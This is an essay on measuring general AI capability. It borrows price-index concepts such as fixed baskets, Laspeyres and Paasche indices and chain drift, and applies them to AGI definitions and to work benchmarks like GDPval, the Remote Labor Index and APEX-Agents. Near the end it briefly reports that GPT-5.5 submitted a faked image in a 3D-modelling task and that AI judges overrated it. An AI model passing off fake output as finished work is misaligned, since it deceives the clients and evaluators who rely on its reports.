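# Fixed Task Lists and Moving Baselines in Measuring General AI Capability

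## Price indices and why they matter for measuring AI

People who measure general AI capability are trying, in some form, to estimate what share of human work AI can do. Forecasters use this share to judge how far away we are from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. Companies and lawmakers use it to decide when safety rules should apply. The share is undefined until someone chooses a list of tasks, a weight for each task, and the date from which the list and weights are taken.

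The share of a job that a machine can do depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose that in 2020 the translators at an agency spend 30 hours of a 40-hour week writing first drafts and 10 hours revising them and dealing with clients. The agency then gets a machine that drafts as well as they do but can do nothing else. Weighted by 2020 hours, the machine can do 75% of the job. By 2026 the translators have handed over nearly all the drafting. They still draft for four hours a week because a few clients insist on it, and they spend the other 36 on revision and clients. Weighted by 2026 hours, the same machine can do 10% of the job. Weighting the two tasks equally, regardless of hours, gives 50%, and all three calculations are correct.

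The list with its weights is a *task basket*. If the tasks and weights stay as they were at a stated date, it is a *fixed basket*, and that date is its *base period*. A standard that people update as work, tools or human performance change is a *moving baseline*. Economists face the same choice between fixing and updating whenever they build a consumer price index (CPI), the usual measure of inflation, whose basket contains consumer purchases instead of work tasks.

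### Laspeyres, Paasche, Fisher and chained indices

A price index compares what a basket of goods costs at two dates. The English economist Joseph Lowe laid out the method in 1823 and already wanted a new basket every five years, according to Diewert and Shimizu's *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction* (2025). Later economists wanted to pin down which quantities belong in the basket, and there are two natural candidates: what people bought in the earlier period, or what they bought in the later one. Write p for a price, q for a quantity, a small number for the period, and Σ for the sum over all goods:

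- Laspeyres index (earlier quantities) = Σp₂q₁ / Σp₁q₁
- Paasche index (later quantities) = Σp₂q₂ / Σp₁q₂
- Fisher index = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)
- Chained index from period 1 to period 3 = (index from 1 to 2) × (index from 2 to 3), with fresh weights in each link

The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a report to the US Senate on the American CPI, gives an example in which beef and chicken each cost $1 a pound in period 1 and a household buys one pound of each. In period 2 beef costs $1.60 and chicken $0.80, and the household buys 0.8 pounds of beef and 2 pounds of chicken. The old basket rises from $2.00 to $2.40, so the Laspeyres index is 1.20, or 20% inflation. The new basket costs $2.88 and would have cost $2.80 at the old prices, so the Paasche index is 1.03, or 3% inflation. The Fisher index is 1.11, or 11% inflation.

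Chaining makes a difference only once there is a third period. Suppose beef then goes to $2.00 a pound, chicken stays at $0.80, and the household now buys 0.6 pounds of beef and 2.4 pounds of chicken.

| Formula | Period 1 to 2 | Period 1 to 3, compared directly | Period 1 to 3, chained through period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 1.20 | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| Paasche | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.11 |
| Fisher | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.22 |

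The gap between the Laspeyres and Paasche indices widens as the direct comparison covers a longer period, here from 17 percentage points to 36. Chaining reduces the gap to 22 points. Diewert and Shimizu regard the two formulas as equally plausible, which is the reason for averaging them. They prefer Fisher's geometric average to a simple average because it is reversible, meaning the index from period 2 to period 1 is exactly the reciprocal of the index from period 1 to period 2.

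### The true cost of living

An average of two answers is only worth having if the truth lies somewhere near it. In 1924 the Russian economist Konüs defined what the truth would be. Let C(u, p) be the least a household must spend, at prices p, to reach a standard of living u. The true cost-of-living index is then

C(u, p₂) / C(u, p₁)

There is one such index for each standard of living, and nobody can observe any of them directly. But Diewert (2021) explains in *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* how the observable indices put limits on them. At the new prices, the household could keep its period 1 standard of living by buying its old basket for $2.40, and a cheaper mix might suit it equally well. So the true index at the old standard of living is at most 1.20, the Laspeyres figure. The same reasoning, applied to the new basket at the old prices, shows that the true index at the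 new standard of living is at least 1.03, the Paasche figure.

Each of these limits applies to a different index and in one direction only, so neither true index necessarily lies between 1.03 and 1.20. Konüs proved a weaker result, that some basket on the straight line between the old and new ones always provides a standard of living at which the true index lies between Paasche and Laspeyres. If the true index is the same at every standard of living, it must lie between them. That requires a household to buy more of everything in unchanged proportions as it gets richer. Diewert (2023), in *Consumer Price Index Theory*, calls this assumption very useful but concedes that the data do not support it. The basic argument also assumes that tastes stay the same and that people shop sensibly. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, has applied the same bounds to AI's effect on people's work.

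### What a fixed basket misses

*Substitution bias* is the error a measure makes by ignoring that people switch to what has become cheaper. In the beef and chicken example, it is the gap between 1.20 and 1.11. The American CPI of the mid-1990s used a Laspeyres-type formula with an old basket. In 1987 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the index, introduced weights based on spending in 1982–84, and it kept them until 1998. Pensions and tax brackets were tied to the index, so the Senate Finance Committee appointed a commission under the Stanford economist Michael Boskin to find out how inaccurate it was.

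The Boskin Commission concluded that the CPI overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Substitution between categories of goods, such as chicken for beef, accounted for 0.15 points, and substitution within a category, such as one kind of apple for another, for 0.25. Shoppers switching to cheaper stores accounted for 0.10. New products and better quality accounted for the remaining 0.60, more than half the total. The Commission expected the overstatement to add $1.07 trillion to the national debt by 2008.

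The *new-goods problem* is that a new product has no base-period price to compare its later price with. In theory, the missing figure is the reservation price, the economist John Hicks's idea of the lowest price at which nobody would have bought the product. In practice, statisticians often wait years before adding the product to the index. Gordon (2006), in *The Boskin Commission Report*, recalls that video recorders and mobile phones entered the CPI a decade or more after they had caught on, so the index missed price falls of 80% or more.

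Quality is harder still to account for, because the item being priced may not be what people want. The CPI used to price a day in hospital. If a better treatment sends patients home sooner, curing them can cost less even if each day becomes more expensive. One study that the Commission cited measured the price of heart-attack care for 1983–94. Based on inputs, the price rose by 3.3% a year, but it fell by 1.1% a year once the researchers put a conservative value on the extra years of life.

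The argument was about the Commission's estimates for quality; hardly anyone disputed its figures for substitution. The Commission had split consumer spending into 27 categories and, where a category lacked research, borrowed estimates from related ones. The BLS objected that no mechanical monthly procedure could produce such numbers. Gordon, a member of the Commission, replied that assuming zero bias where nobody has done the research is also a guess. That seems right to me, but it does not make the borrowed estimates good, and his own later work on clothing and rents cut the bias estimate for quality and new products from about 0.6 to 0.4.

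The undisputed part of the estimate, the bias from substitution between categories, changed more. The Commission had put it at 0.15 points a year, but between 2000 and 2006 the ordinary CPI rose 0.38 points a year faster than a chained version that allowed for this substitution. Gordon's revised estimate of the total bias for 1995–96 was 1.2 to 1.3 points a year.

A bias measured in one period also gives little information about the bias in others. Gordon extrapolated an annual bias of 1.5% back to 1569, the year the painter Pieter Brueghel the Elder died. This implied a median income of $5.60 a year in modern prices, enough to buy 0.8 ounces of potatoes a day and nothing else. Brueghel painted well-fed burghers, which suggests that people were not that poor, so at some point the bias must have been close to zero or negative.

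Statistical agencies changed their methods considerably after 1996, though they had already planned some of the changes. From January 1999 the BLS combined most prices within a category by a geometric mean (multiply n price ratios together and take the nth root), which allows for substitution and lowered measured inflation by about 0.2 points a year. It began to adjust the prices of computers and televisions by hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature of a product adds to its price. It also introduced a chained CPI. A 2017 law tied federal income tax brackets to this index, but Social Security benefits still follow a fixed-weight one. Moulton (2018), in *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity*, put the remaining bias in the headline CPI at about 0.85 points a year. Two decades of work had therefore removed roughly a quarter of the bias, mostly the part that a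 better formula could correct.

### Chain drift

Updating the weights every period, as a chained index does, can introduce a new error. In the beef and chicken example, suppose both prices return to their original $1 in period 3. The household has a freezer full of cheap chicken, so it buys one pound of beef and only 0.2 pounds of chicken. A direct comparison of periods 1 and 3 gives 1.00 by any of the formulas, but the chained Fisher index gives 0.90 and stays there after the freezer is empty and shopping returns to normal. The chained Laspeyres index is too high, at 1.17.

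Economists call this *chain drift*. Diewert attributes it mainly to stockpiling of this kind, and reports that it gave agencies implausibly low price levels when they chained detailed data from shop scanners. A chained index can depend on the path prices took as well as their starting and ending levels, and so can real GDP.

Fear of drift delayed the BLS's move to more frequent weight updates. It went from updating weights about once a decade to every two years in 2002, and to yearly updates only in 2023, after new research had found no significant upward bias from them (BLS, *Weight (wait) up! Increasing the Relevance of Consumer Price Index Weights*, 2023). *Hedonic Prices and Quality Adjusted Price Indices Powered by AI* (Bajari, Cen and colleagues, 2021) shows how much the method can matter, using clothing prices at Amazon over 2013–2017. Its preferred index, adjusted for quality and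 chained once a year, fell by 0.98% a year, while a Fisher index restricted to products on sale in both periods fell by 3.12%. The official CPI for clothing, which covers other shops too, fell by 0.31%. Drift is only one possible reason for the gaps, since the indices also treat quality differently.

Methods that compare many periods at once largely remove the drift. But each new period changes the whole set of results, and someone has to decide how to join the new set to the figures already published. Diewert and Shimizu call this the extension problem.

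### From goods to tasks

When a price index is applied to AI, tasks take the place of goods, and the time or money needed to complete a task takes the place of its price. The quantity is how often people do the task, and the spending share becomes a task weight, such as the task's share of working hours. The Laspeyres index can also be written as Σs₁(p₂/p₁), where s₁ is each good's share of spending in the earlier period. If the machine's drafts take no human time, the index for the translation agency is 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The 2020 basket of work now takes a quarter of the human hours it used to, which is equivalent to the 75% answer.

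The translation also shows why the 10% answer is odd. Hours are a form of spending, with hours per draft as the price and the number of drafts as the quantity. Drafting hours collapsed because each draft now takes people much less time. The agency may well be producing more drafts than ever, but weights based on the hours people still work shrink for the tasks AI has taken over. Whether a task gains or loses weight when AI reduces the time it takes depends on how much more of it people then want. In the Commission's example, the price of chicken fell by a fifth, the household bought twice as much, and chicken's share of spending rose from 50% to 56%.

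The other difficulties with price indices also arise in measuring AI. The 2020 basket hardly included the task of checking a machine's drafts. A task that no system can do yet has no AI price to enter, like a good not yet on sale. Quality is at least as hard to account for as it was for hospitals. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that AI systems often improve with no change in price, and that the unit of output is unclear. A song, for example, could be measured by its length or its complexity. They want official statistics to follow tasks and outcomes more closely.

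The analogy is weakest where it relies on markets. Household spending shows how much each good matters to buyers, and the CPI takes its weights from that spending. Nobody buys answers to test questions, so whoever writes an AI test has to choose the weights, and counting every question equally is also a choice. Keynes criticised price indices that weighted all goods equally because they ignored how much each good mattered in people's budgets. The same criticism applies to a test score that is simply the percentage of questions answered correctly.

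AI developers can also exploit a published list in a way that grocers cannot. A grocer who cuts the price of the listed apples loses money on every apple sold, and shoppers do pay less. A developer can train a model on the listed tasks, or on close copies of them, and raise its score without making it much better at anything else. A fixed list of AI tasks can thus go out of date even if the work itself stays the same. Test makers can keep the tasks secret or replace them, but replacing them means linking the old scores to the new ones, and errors in those links can build up much as they do in a chained index.

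## Which date's work a definition of AGI refers to

The best-known definition of AGI does not mention a date. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That could mean most of the work people did in 2018, or most of the work they are doing when someone applies the definition, by which time they may have handed much of the 2018 work to machines. OpenAI's new principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but critics and forecasters still argue over the 2018 wording.

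Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. This is a fixed basket with 2020 as its base period. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his post about a draft of the same report, instead weights the tasks by their value in 2022. A two-year difference probably changes the weights very little, but a difference of several decades can determine the answer.

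### Physical work, whole jobs, adoption and cost

Early definitions of AGI covered anything a person could do, including making coffee and fixing a car. When robotics fell behind the rest of computing, most researchers narrowed the term to tasks done at a computer, and more recently to those with economic value, as Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* recounts. OpenAI's wording does not exclude physical work, but Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that compares nine definitions, infer from the 2021 closure of OpenAI's robotics division that the company does not mean to include it. In their own framework, physical skills make a system more general but are not required for AGI. METR's *AGI*, a briefing on definitions, uses the term for AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work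 and do it as well as an expert, even on complex projects that last for months.

Davidson classifies the parts of a job separately, and counts as cognitive every part that someone could in principle do remotely or that the brain does. Part of plumbing is therefore cognitive, because plumbers have to interpret what they see.

Counting tasks and counting whole jobs can give very different results. The drafting machine at the translation agency can do 75% of the 2020 hours without being able to do any whole job. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes OpenAI's definition to mean that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. Davidson counts tasks, though he thinks it is hard to automate only part of a job because the tasks depend on one another and firms have organised them around one person who knows the context. Reorganising usually takes decades.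 If AI improves much faster than that, it may become able to take over a fifth of a job only shortly before it can take over all of it.

Definitions also differ on whether AI has to be in use. Morris and colleagues think technical ability should be enough, since legal and social obstacles can keep a capable system out of the workplace. Davidson's position is in between. He counts a task if AI could "readily" do it, meaning that adapting the workflow would be profitable and that organisations could adapt it within a year if they prioritised it. He also distinguishes performing a task from automating it, which requires enough computing power to replace everyone now doing it.

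However, he relied on adoption to estimate where AI stood in 2023. Published estimates put the AI market at $10–100 billion, while 1% of what the world pays for human work would be about $500 billion, so he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. This conclusion follows only if firms were already using AI for most of what it could profitably do and were paying roughly what it was worth to them.

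The word "profitable" also implies a cost limit, which OpenAI's definition lacks. Todd states one explicitly in his milestone for remote work, which AI must do for no more than a skilled human costs. Such a limit can change whether a system qualifies. Science News reported that OpenAI's o3 model cost about $30 per task in an efficient setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. With a limit of $100 per task, only the efficient setting would count. A cost limit needs a date too, because wages and computing prices both change.

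### Definitions based on abilities

Defining AGI by mental abilities is one way to avoid choosing a year's work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides the score equally among ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. A system needs 100% to be an AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

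Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition describes human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, so a system's score stays the same if an occupation disappears. The test battery still depends partly on the date, because one sample general-knowledge question asks who the president of the United States is, and what a well-educated adult knows changes from one generation to the next.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also start from psychology and list ten abilities, but their list differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues. It includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking). They measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues count it as a tenth of AGI. They also use a different comparison group, a representative sample of adults who have finished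 secondary school and who work on the same unpublished tasks as the AI systems, under the same conditions. Each system gets a percentile for each ability.

Morris and colleagues compare AI systems with skilled adults. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional AGI" the 99th. For English writing, for example, only adults who are fluent and literate in English count. Whether these adults may use AI tools is an open question. They suggest that it may be better to judge a self-driving car's safety against a driver with modern safety aids than against one without. But the human standard would then rise as tools improve, and a car could fall to a lower level without driving any worse.

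François Chollet, whose definition the ARC Prize organisation uses, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it already knows, how much experience it gets and how hard it is to generalise. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* defines an AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. ARC Prize rejects the economic definition because developers can make a system skilled at a known task by giving it enough training data. Its puzzles require only knowledge that people have from birth or acquire very early, so they should not go out of date as jobs change.

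| Definition | What counts | Date of the tasks | Physical work | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Economically valuable work | None given | Not excluded | Humans |
| Davidson | Cognitive tasks, by economic value | 2020 | Only the mental part | A human professional |
| Morris and colleagues | Cognitive tasks, including learning | Testers keep adding tasks | Not required | Skilled adults |
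| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten mental abilities | None given | Excluded | A well-educated adult |
| ARC Prize | Learning unfamiliar tasks | Tasks must be new to the system | Not mentioned | Human learning efficiency |

ARC Prize measures learning efficiency on puzzles, which does not show how much work AI can do. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that there was nothing general about ARC: "It's so specific and weird." Anyone who wants to know about jobs, wages or economic growth still needs a list of work from a specified date.

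### One AI system, three percentages

Suppose people work 100 hours in the base year, and AI later becomes able to do 60 of them. People hand those 60 hours over to AI and take up other work, so they still work 100 hours. AI could do 10 of their current hours. The work AI does now costs as much as 5 hours of human work.

| Basket | Calculation | Share AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Base-year work | 60 / 100 | 60% |
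| Work people do now | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| All work done now, at current cost | (10 + 5) / (100 + 5) | 14% |

The 10% figure excludes all the work machines have already taken over. The 14% figure includes that work, but only at its new, low cost. If that cost fell further, to the equivalent of 1 hour, the share would drop to 11/101, or 11%, though AI could do the same things as before. So a measure that weights all current work by its cost can fall because AI has improved.

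You could instead count the machines' work at the 60 hours it used to take people. The share is then 70/160, or 44%. But that share depends on how much people use the machines. If they order ten times as much of the work because it has become so cheap, the share rises to 610/700, or 87%. Nobody would have bought that much at the old price, so 87% exaggerates how much the extra work is worth to the buyers. Measures of household spending have the same problem when they value new quantities at old prices.

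### The case for each date

Users of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI forecasts, argued in 2025 over which date's work a definition of AGI should refer to. In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, ParrotRobot (2025) pointed out that more than half of England's workers used to be in agriculture, yet it would make no sense to say that farm machines outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ParrotRobot preferred to read OpenAI's definition as requiring that AI could still do more than half of valuable work after the economy had adjusted. Wages would then be far less than half of GDP, and AI's income more than half.

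A user called robo disagreed and imagined someone in 1800 phoning 2025 to find out how important mechanised farming will be. The caller asks what share of the economy it makes up and hears a tiny number, then asks about top hats, hears another tiny number, and concludes that neither will matter much to humanity. robo worried that remote work by AI might similarly become almost free while manual work by humans stayed valuable, so AI would look unimportant when measured by current value, as in the drop from 14% to 11% above.

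ParrotRobot replied that people in such a world would not say they had AGI, because AI could not do most of what they did themselves. If today's work were the standard, AGI could also "arrive" through 50 years of ordinary software that did slightly more each year.

Both choices of date are reasonable because they serve different purposes. A fixed date makes a forecast possible to settle, because two people with the same task list and the same system should get the same answer in 2030 as in 2040. It also shows large changes that shares of current work can hide. A definition based on current work is closer to what most people mean by AGI, a machine that could take over their work now. But ParrotRobot combined a test of ability with a test of income, and the two can give opposite results. AI might be able to do more than half of all work and still earn much less than half of all income, if competition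 made it cheap enough. The test of ability is the better of the two.

It is also hard to infer what AI can do from the work people still do. Even if people work a full week, AI may be able to do their jobs. In the economic model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), computers can do all valuable work once AGI exists, but people may still be the only ones doing some of it. *What will remain for people to do* gives possible reasons: people may keep the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest, customers may prefer a human, and some decisions may seem to require human moral judgement.

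The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, thinks the economic definition fails whichever date's work it refers to. He argues that once machines do some kind of work well, it becomes less valuable and people find something else to do. A thousand years ago, he notes, nobody could have imagined management consultants or rheumatologists. He finds it "preposterous" to claim that a technology would be better than us at work we invented in response to it, and concludes that AGI is a useless concept.

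History supports the first half of this argument, and later evidence on new job titles shows how much work is new. The second half is much weaker, because past machines could not learn new jobs and an AI system might. If it can learn unfamiliar work as quickly as people can, inventing new work gives people a short head start at most. Whether Togelius is right therefore depends on how well AI learns new tasks, which is what Chollet's definition concerns.

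### Farm work since 1800

Farming employed 74.4% of the American labour force in 1800 and 55.8% in 1860, according to *U. S. Labor Force Estimates and Economic Growth, 1800-1860* (Weiss, 1992). For 2000, *Share of US labor force working in agriculture* (Hicks), a blog post without sources, gives 1.5%, though its figure for 1840, 64%, is between the two estimates in Weiss's table. The United States still exports a great deal of food, as Hicks notes, so Americans did not leave farming simply because other countries fed them.

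Suppose, generously, that machines can now do all the farm work of 1800. They can then do 74% of the work of 1800, but farm machines could take over at most another 1.5% of the work of 2000, which is the sort of tiny number robo's caller would hear. One of the largest changes in economic history is therefore obvious when measured with the 1800 basket and barely visible with the 2000 basket. The 1800 basket would also give farming a huge weight and top hats a small one, so the caller could tell them apart.

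But the old basket has the fault ParrotRobot described, because farm machinery meets a standard of "most" of the work of 1800. A newsletter item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, *Researchers propose a taxonomy for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, makes the same complaint about OpenAI's wording, which it says would have described the internal combustion engine in the early 1900s, when agriculture was 70% of the world's work. That is a little unfair, since an engine is not "highly autonomous" and a tractor needs a driver. But even a fully autonomous tractor would not be general, because it could do none of the jobs of the other quarter of workers in 1800.

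A higher threshold removes most of this problem, which arises when a definition combines an old date with a threshold of "most". Farm machines can do no more than 74% of the 1800 basket because the rest of the work needs other abilities. Davidson, who uses a fixed date, guesses that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700 by methods that come nowhere near automating all of them. He accepts that AI could do 20% of the tasks of 2020 in a similarly limited way and that this might feel like ordinary progress. But his end point is 100%, which would require AI to do the work of people who train for new jobs, start companies and do research. A system that could do all this would probably also be good at much of the work people invented later.

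An old date can also make AI look worse. A chatbot that could do much of the office work of 2020 would do badly if measured against the physical work of 1800. Togelius imagines taking a language model to the distant past, with a computer and a large battery. The model could not sow, milk cows or build boats, and an economy of farmers can support only a few advisers.

The farm figures also show that naming a date settles what work a definition covers only if good records were kept at the time. Weiss puts farming's share of the labor force in 1800 at 74.4%, while the older series from Lebergott's *Labor Force and Employment, 1800–1960* puts it at 83.3%. They differ partly because Weiss assumed that fewer enslaved people worked in farming. If a definition required machines to do 80% of the work of 1800, farm machines would meet it by Lebergott's figures but not by Weiss's.

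As machines took over most farm work, people moved into other work, which fits Togelius's account. The labour force grew from just over 35% of the population in 1800 to about 51% in 2000, according to the Historical Statistics of the United States (2006). Combined with the farm shares, these figures mean that about 26 of every 100 Americans worked on farms in 1800 and 9 did other work. In 2000, fewer than one worked on a farm and about 50 did other work. The figures leave out unpaid work, so part of the increase may come from people moving into paid jobs from work they already did at home.

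### Updating a standard and moving the goalposts

Hendrycks and colleagues complain that AGI is "a constantly moving goalpost", because the criteria shift whenever AI masters something that seemed to require human intellect. Togelius thinks this is unavoidable, since people judge what needs intelligence partly by what machines can already do. But dropping coffee-making and car repair from the definition moved the goalpost the other way, making AGI easier to reach.

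Changing a standard can be legitimate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now updates the weights in the Consumer Price Index every year, on a schedule and from spending data. It would be cheating if the bureau waited for the inflation figure and then chose a basket that gave a better one. Likewise, an update to an AI standard is legitimate if the earlier result still stands for the earlier test, and either the work has changed or the test has a fault that would matter whatever the score. It is not legitimate to decide that a task never mattered just because a machine has now done it.

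In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. Language models pass some versions of it, and Morris and colleagues reject it as a test of AGI. Their objection is much older than the models, though its timing looks suspicious. Work on chatbots in 1966 had already shown how easily people are fooled. It is fair to conclude that the test was already a poor test of general intelligence when machines passed some versions of it.

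Morris and colleagues' proposed replacement is harder to defend against this complaint. They want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general intelligence could do. They expect the pass mark to be very high but decline to set one, and they leave the procedure for agreeing on new tasks to others. A sceptic could therefore keep adding tasks until the system failed.

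ARC Prize changes its tasks more openly. It looks for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI, to show what gap remains. Because it announces this in advance, it is fair to replace puzzles that AI has solved with new ones. But a low score on tasks chosen because AI fails them cannot show what share of human ability AI has.

Todd predicted that even 100% on the ten-ability battery would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to test. He made this prediction in advance, when the published score for GPT-5 was 57%. But he did not name the missing abilities, so he could choose them later. The LessWrong post *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* recommends saying which milestone you expect to matter and why, so that events can prove you wrong.

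Settling the wording in advance matters most when money depends on the answer, as it did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Continuing to score systems on the old list after adopting a new one also helps. In the example above, a lab that switched from base-year work to current work would see its result fall from 60% to 10%. Reporting both figures would show that the fall came from the change of list rather than a loss of ability, and that AI had learned to do the 60 hours of base-year work.

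## Choosing and weighting the tasks

Anyone who has settled on a year's work still has to turn it into tasks that a machine can attempt and a grader can mark. Suppose they divide the work into kinds. Let rᵢ be the share of tasks of kind i that an AI system passes, and wᵢ the weight of that kind, with the weights adding up to 1. The system's score is then

Σwᵢrᵢ

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, generalize this to average performance over a probability distribution of tasks. They argue that the distribution shifts as people find new uses for AI, so testers should draw a varied sample at each evaluation instead of assuming a fixed set will stay representative. This approach still requires someone to decide what the distribution is.

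Two tests from October 2025 show how much scores depend on the choice of tasks. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared the work of AI models with that of professionals in 44 occupations. *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for paying clients. Both papers describe their tasks as economically valuable work, but GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on RLI.

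### Which work to include

Lists of American work tasks usually start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation by its tasks. The department surveys workers, and sometimes experts on an occupation, about how relevant and important each task is and how often it is done. It updates occupations in batches, so each release combines ratings from different years, and a task list based on it has no single base period.

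O*NET does not record how long a task takes. Its frequency rating is a seven-point scale on which a yearly task gets 1 and a daily task 5. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated each task's weight by dividing each of its three ratings by that rating's maximum and averaging the results. On frequency alone, a daily task counts five times as much as a yearly one, although people do it more than 200 times as often. This probably mattered little because they used the weights only to decide which occupations were mostly digital, but such weights would be a poor guide to working time.

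The list also has gaps. In the two releases that Patwardhan and colleagues used, 36 detailed occupations had no task ratings, among them paramedics and software developers. American software developers earn $239 billion a year in total, more than any other occupation in GDPval except general managers and registered nurses. Another 47 categories, such as "Designers, All Other", had no tasks at all.

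Even a complete list of this kind leaves out much of what makes a job hard. O*NET includes some coordination, but only as separate duties. It does not show who has to wait for whom, how a worker finds out what the client really wants, or the small fixes that nobody writes down. Mazeika and colleagues add that even its most detailed activities are very generic, such as "Read materials to determine needed actions". A test could cover that entry with almost any office task.

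For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues chose the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Within each sector, they chose up to five occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the occupation's tasks were digital by the weights above. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classified the tasks as digital or not. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year. Registered nurses met the 60% threshold, which suggests the threshold was generous, and GDPval covers only the part of nursing that someone can do at a computer.

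Mazeika and colleagues thought O*NET unsuitable for freelance work, so they began with the 64 categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that involve physical labour, teamwork, contact with clients or results that take time to appear. They also dropped content writing, because AI could already do many such projects and including them "would not provide much information". Excluding these projects is sensible for tracking progress from year to year, but it lowers the score, so GPT-5's score of 1.7% is not an estimate of how much freelance work the model could do.

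Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think it is a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP or from O*NET. They expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few sectors, so their test covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and omits government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12% when they released the test in November 2026. The test is useful for comparing models on the most lucrative work, but it cannot show what share of all work AI can do, because they chose the fields by how much revenue they expect AI to earn there.

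### Finding the tasks

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's tasks, basing each one on work they had done. A task consists of a request, usually with files attached, and the finished product. The full set has 1,320 tasks, or 30 for each occupation, with a median length of four hours. Graders scored the models on a subset of 220 tasks, which Patwardhan and colleagues published. This subset involves 63% of O*NET's broad work activities but only 14% of its specific tasks, so how representative it looks depends on which level of O*NET is used.

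For the RLI, Mazeika and colleagues mostly bought finished projects from freelancers, at an average of $41 each. The median project had originally taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects include animated product videos, architectural drawings, logos and browser games. The freelancers decided which projects to offer, and Mazeika and colleagues removed any they could not turn into self-contained tests.

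Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) used a third method in *APEX-Agents*. They built 33 simulated workplaces with files and software, in which an AI agent has to find what it needs. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote 480 tasks for them, split equally among the three fields. Tasks in the same workplace share files, so the 480 tasks provide less independent evidence than 480 unrelated ones would.

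None of these sets is a random sample of work. If the RLI's 240 projects were treated as a random sample, a score of 41% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That margin accounts only for chance in which projects were selected, not for the choice of categories, which could affect the score far more.

### Comparing AI's work with a person's

On GDPval, a professional from the task's occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes over an hour. A model succeeds when the grader rates its work as better than or equal to the human's. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

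The RLI's graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. Three people judge each project, taking 11 minutes on average, and the majority decides. They agreed 94% of the time, but this doesn't show that they were more reliable than graders who agree 71% of the time. Almost everything failed in 2025, and two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every pass. They also rechecked 50 randomly chosen results and found no wrongly failed work, so the rate of such errors was probably below 5.8%, a limit more than twice the best score at the time.

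APEX-Agents uses a checklist instead. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) explains that an AI judge marks each criterion, and an agent passes a task only if it meets all of them. This rule can lower scores a lot. An agent that meets each of five criteria 90% of the time, independently, would score 90% if the criteria were averaged, but it passes only 59% of tasks.

AI judges are cheap but can be badly wrong. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold when the Center for AI Safety, which developed the RLI with the data company Scale AI, tried them in 2026. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked image, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

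GDPval and the RLI also differ in what score counts as human level. If a second professional did GDPval's tasks, graders should prefer that person's work about half the time, so a score slightly above 50%, allowing for ties, means that AI matches the professionals. On the RLI, a second competent freelancer should satisfy most clients and so score well above 50%. Neither paper reports a second human's score, which would be a useful addition to both tests.

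### The scores, and why they are so far apart

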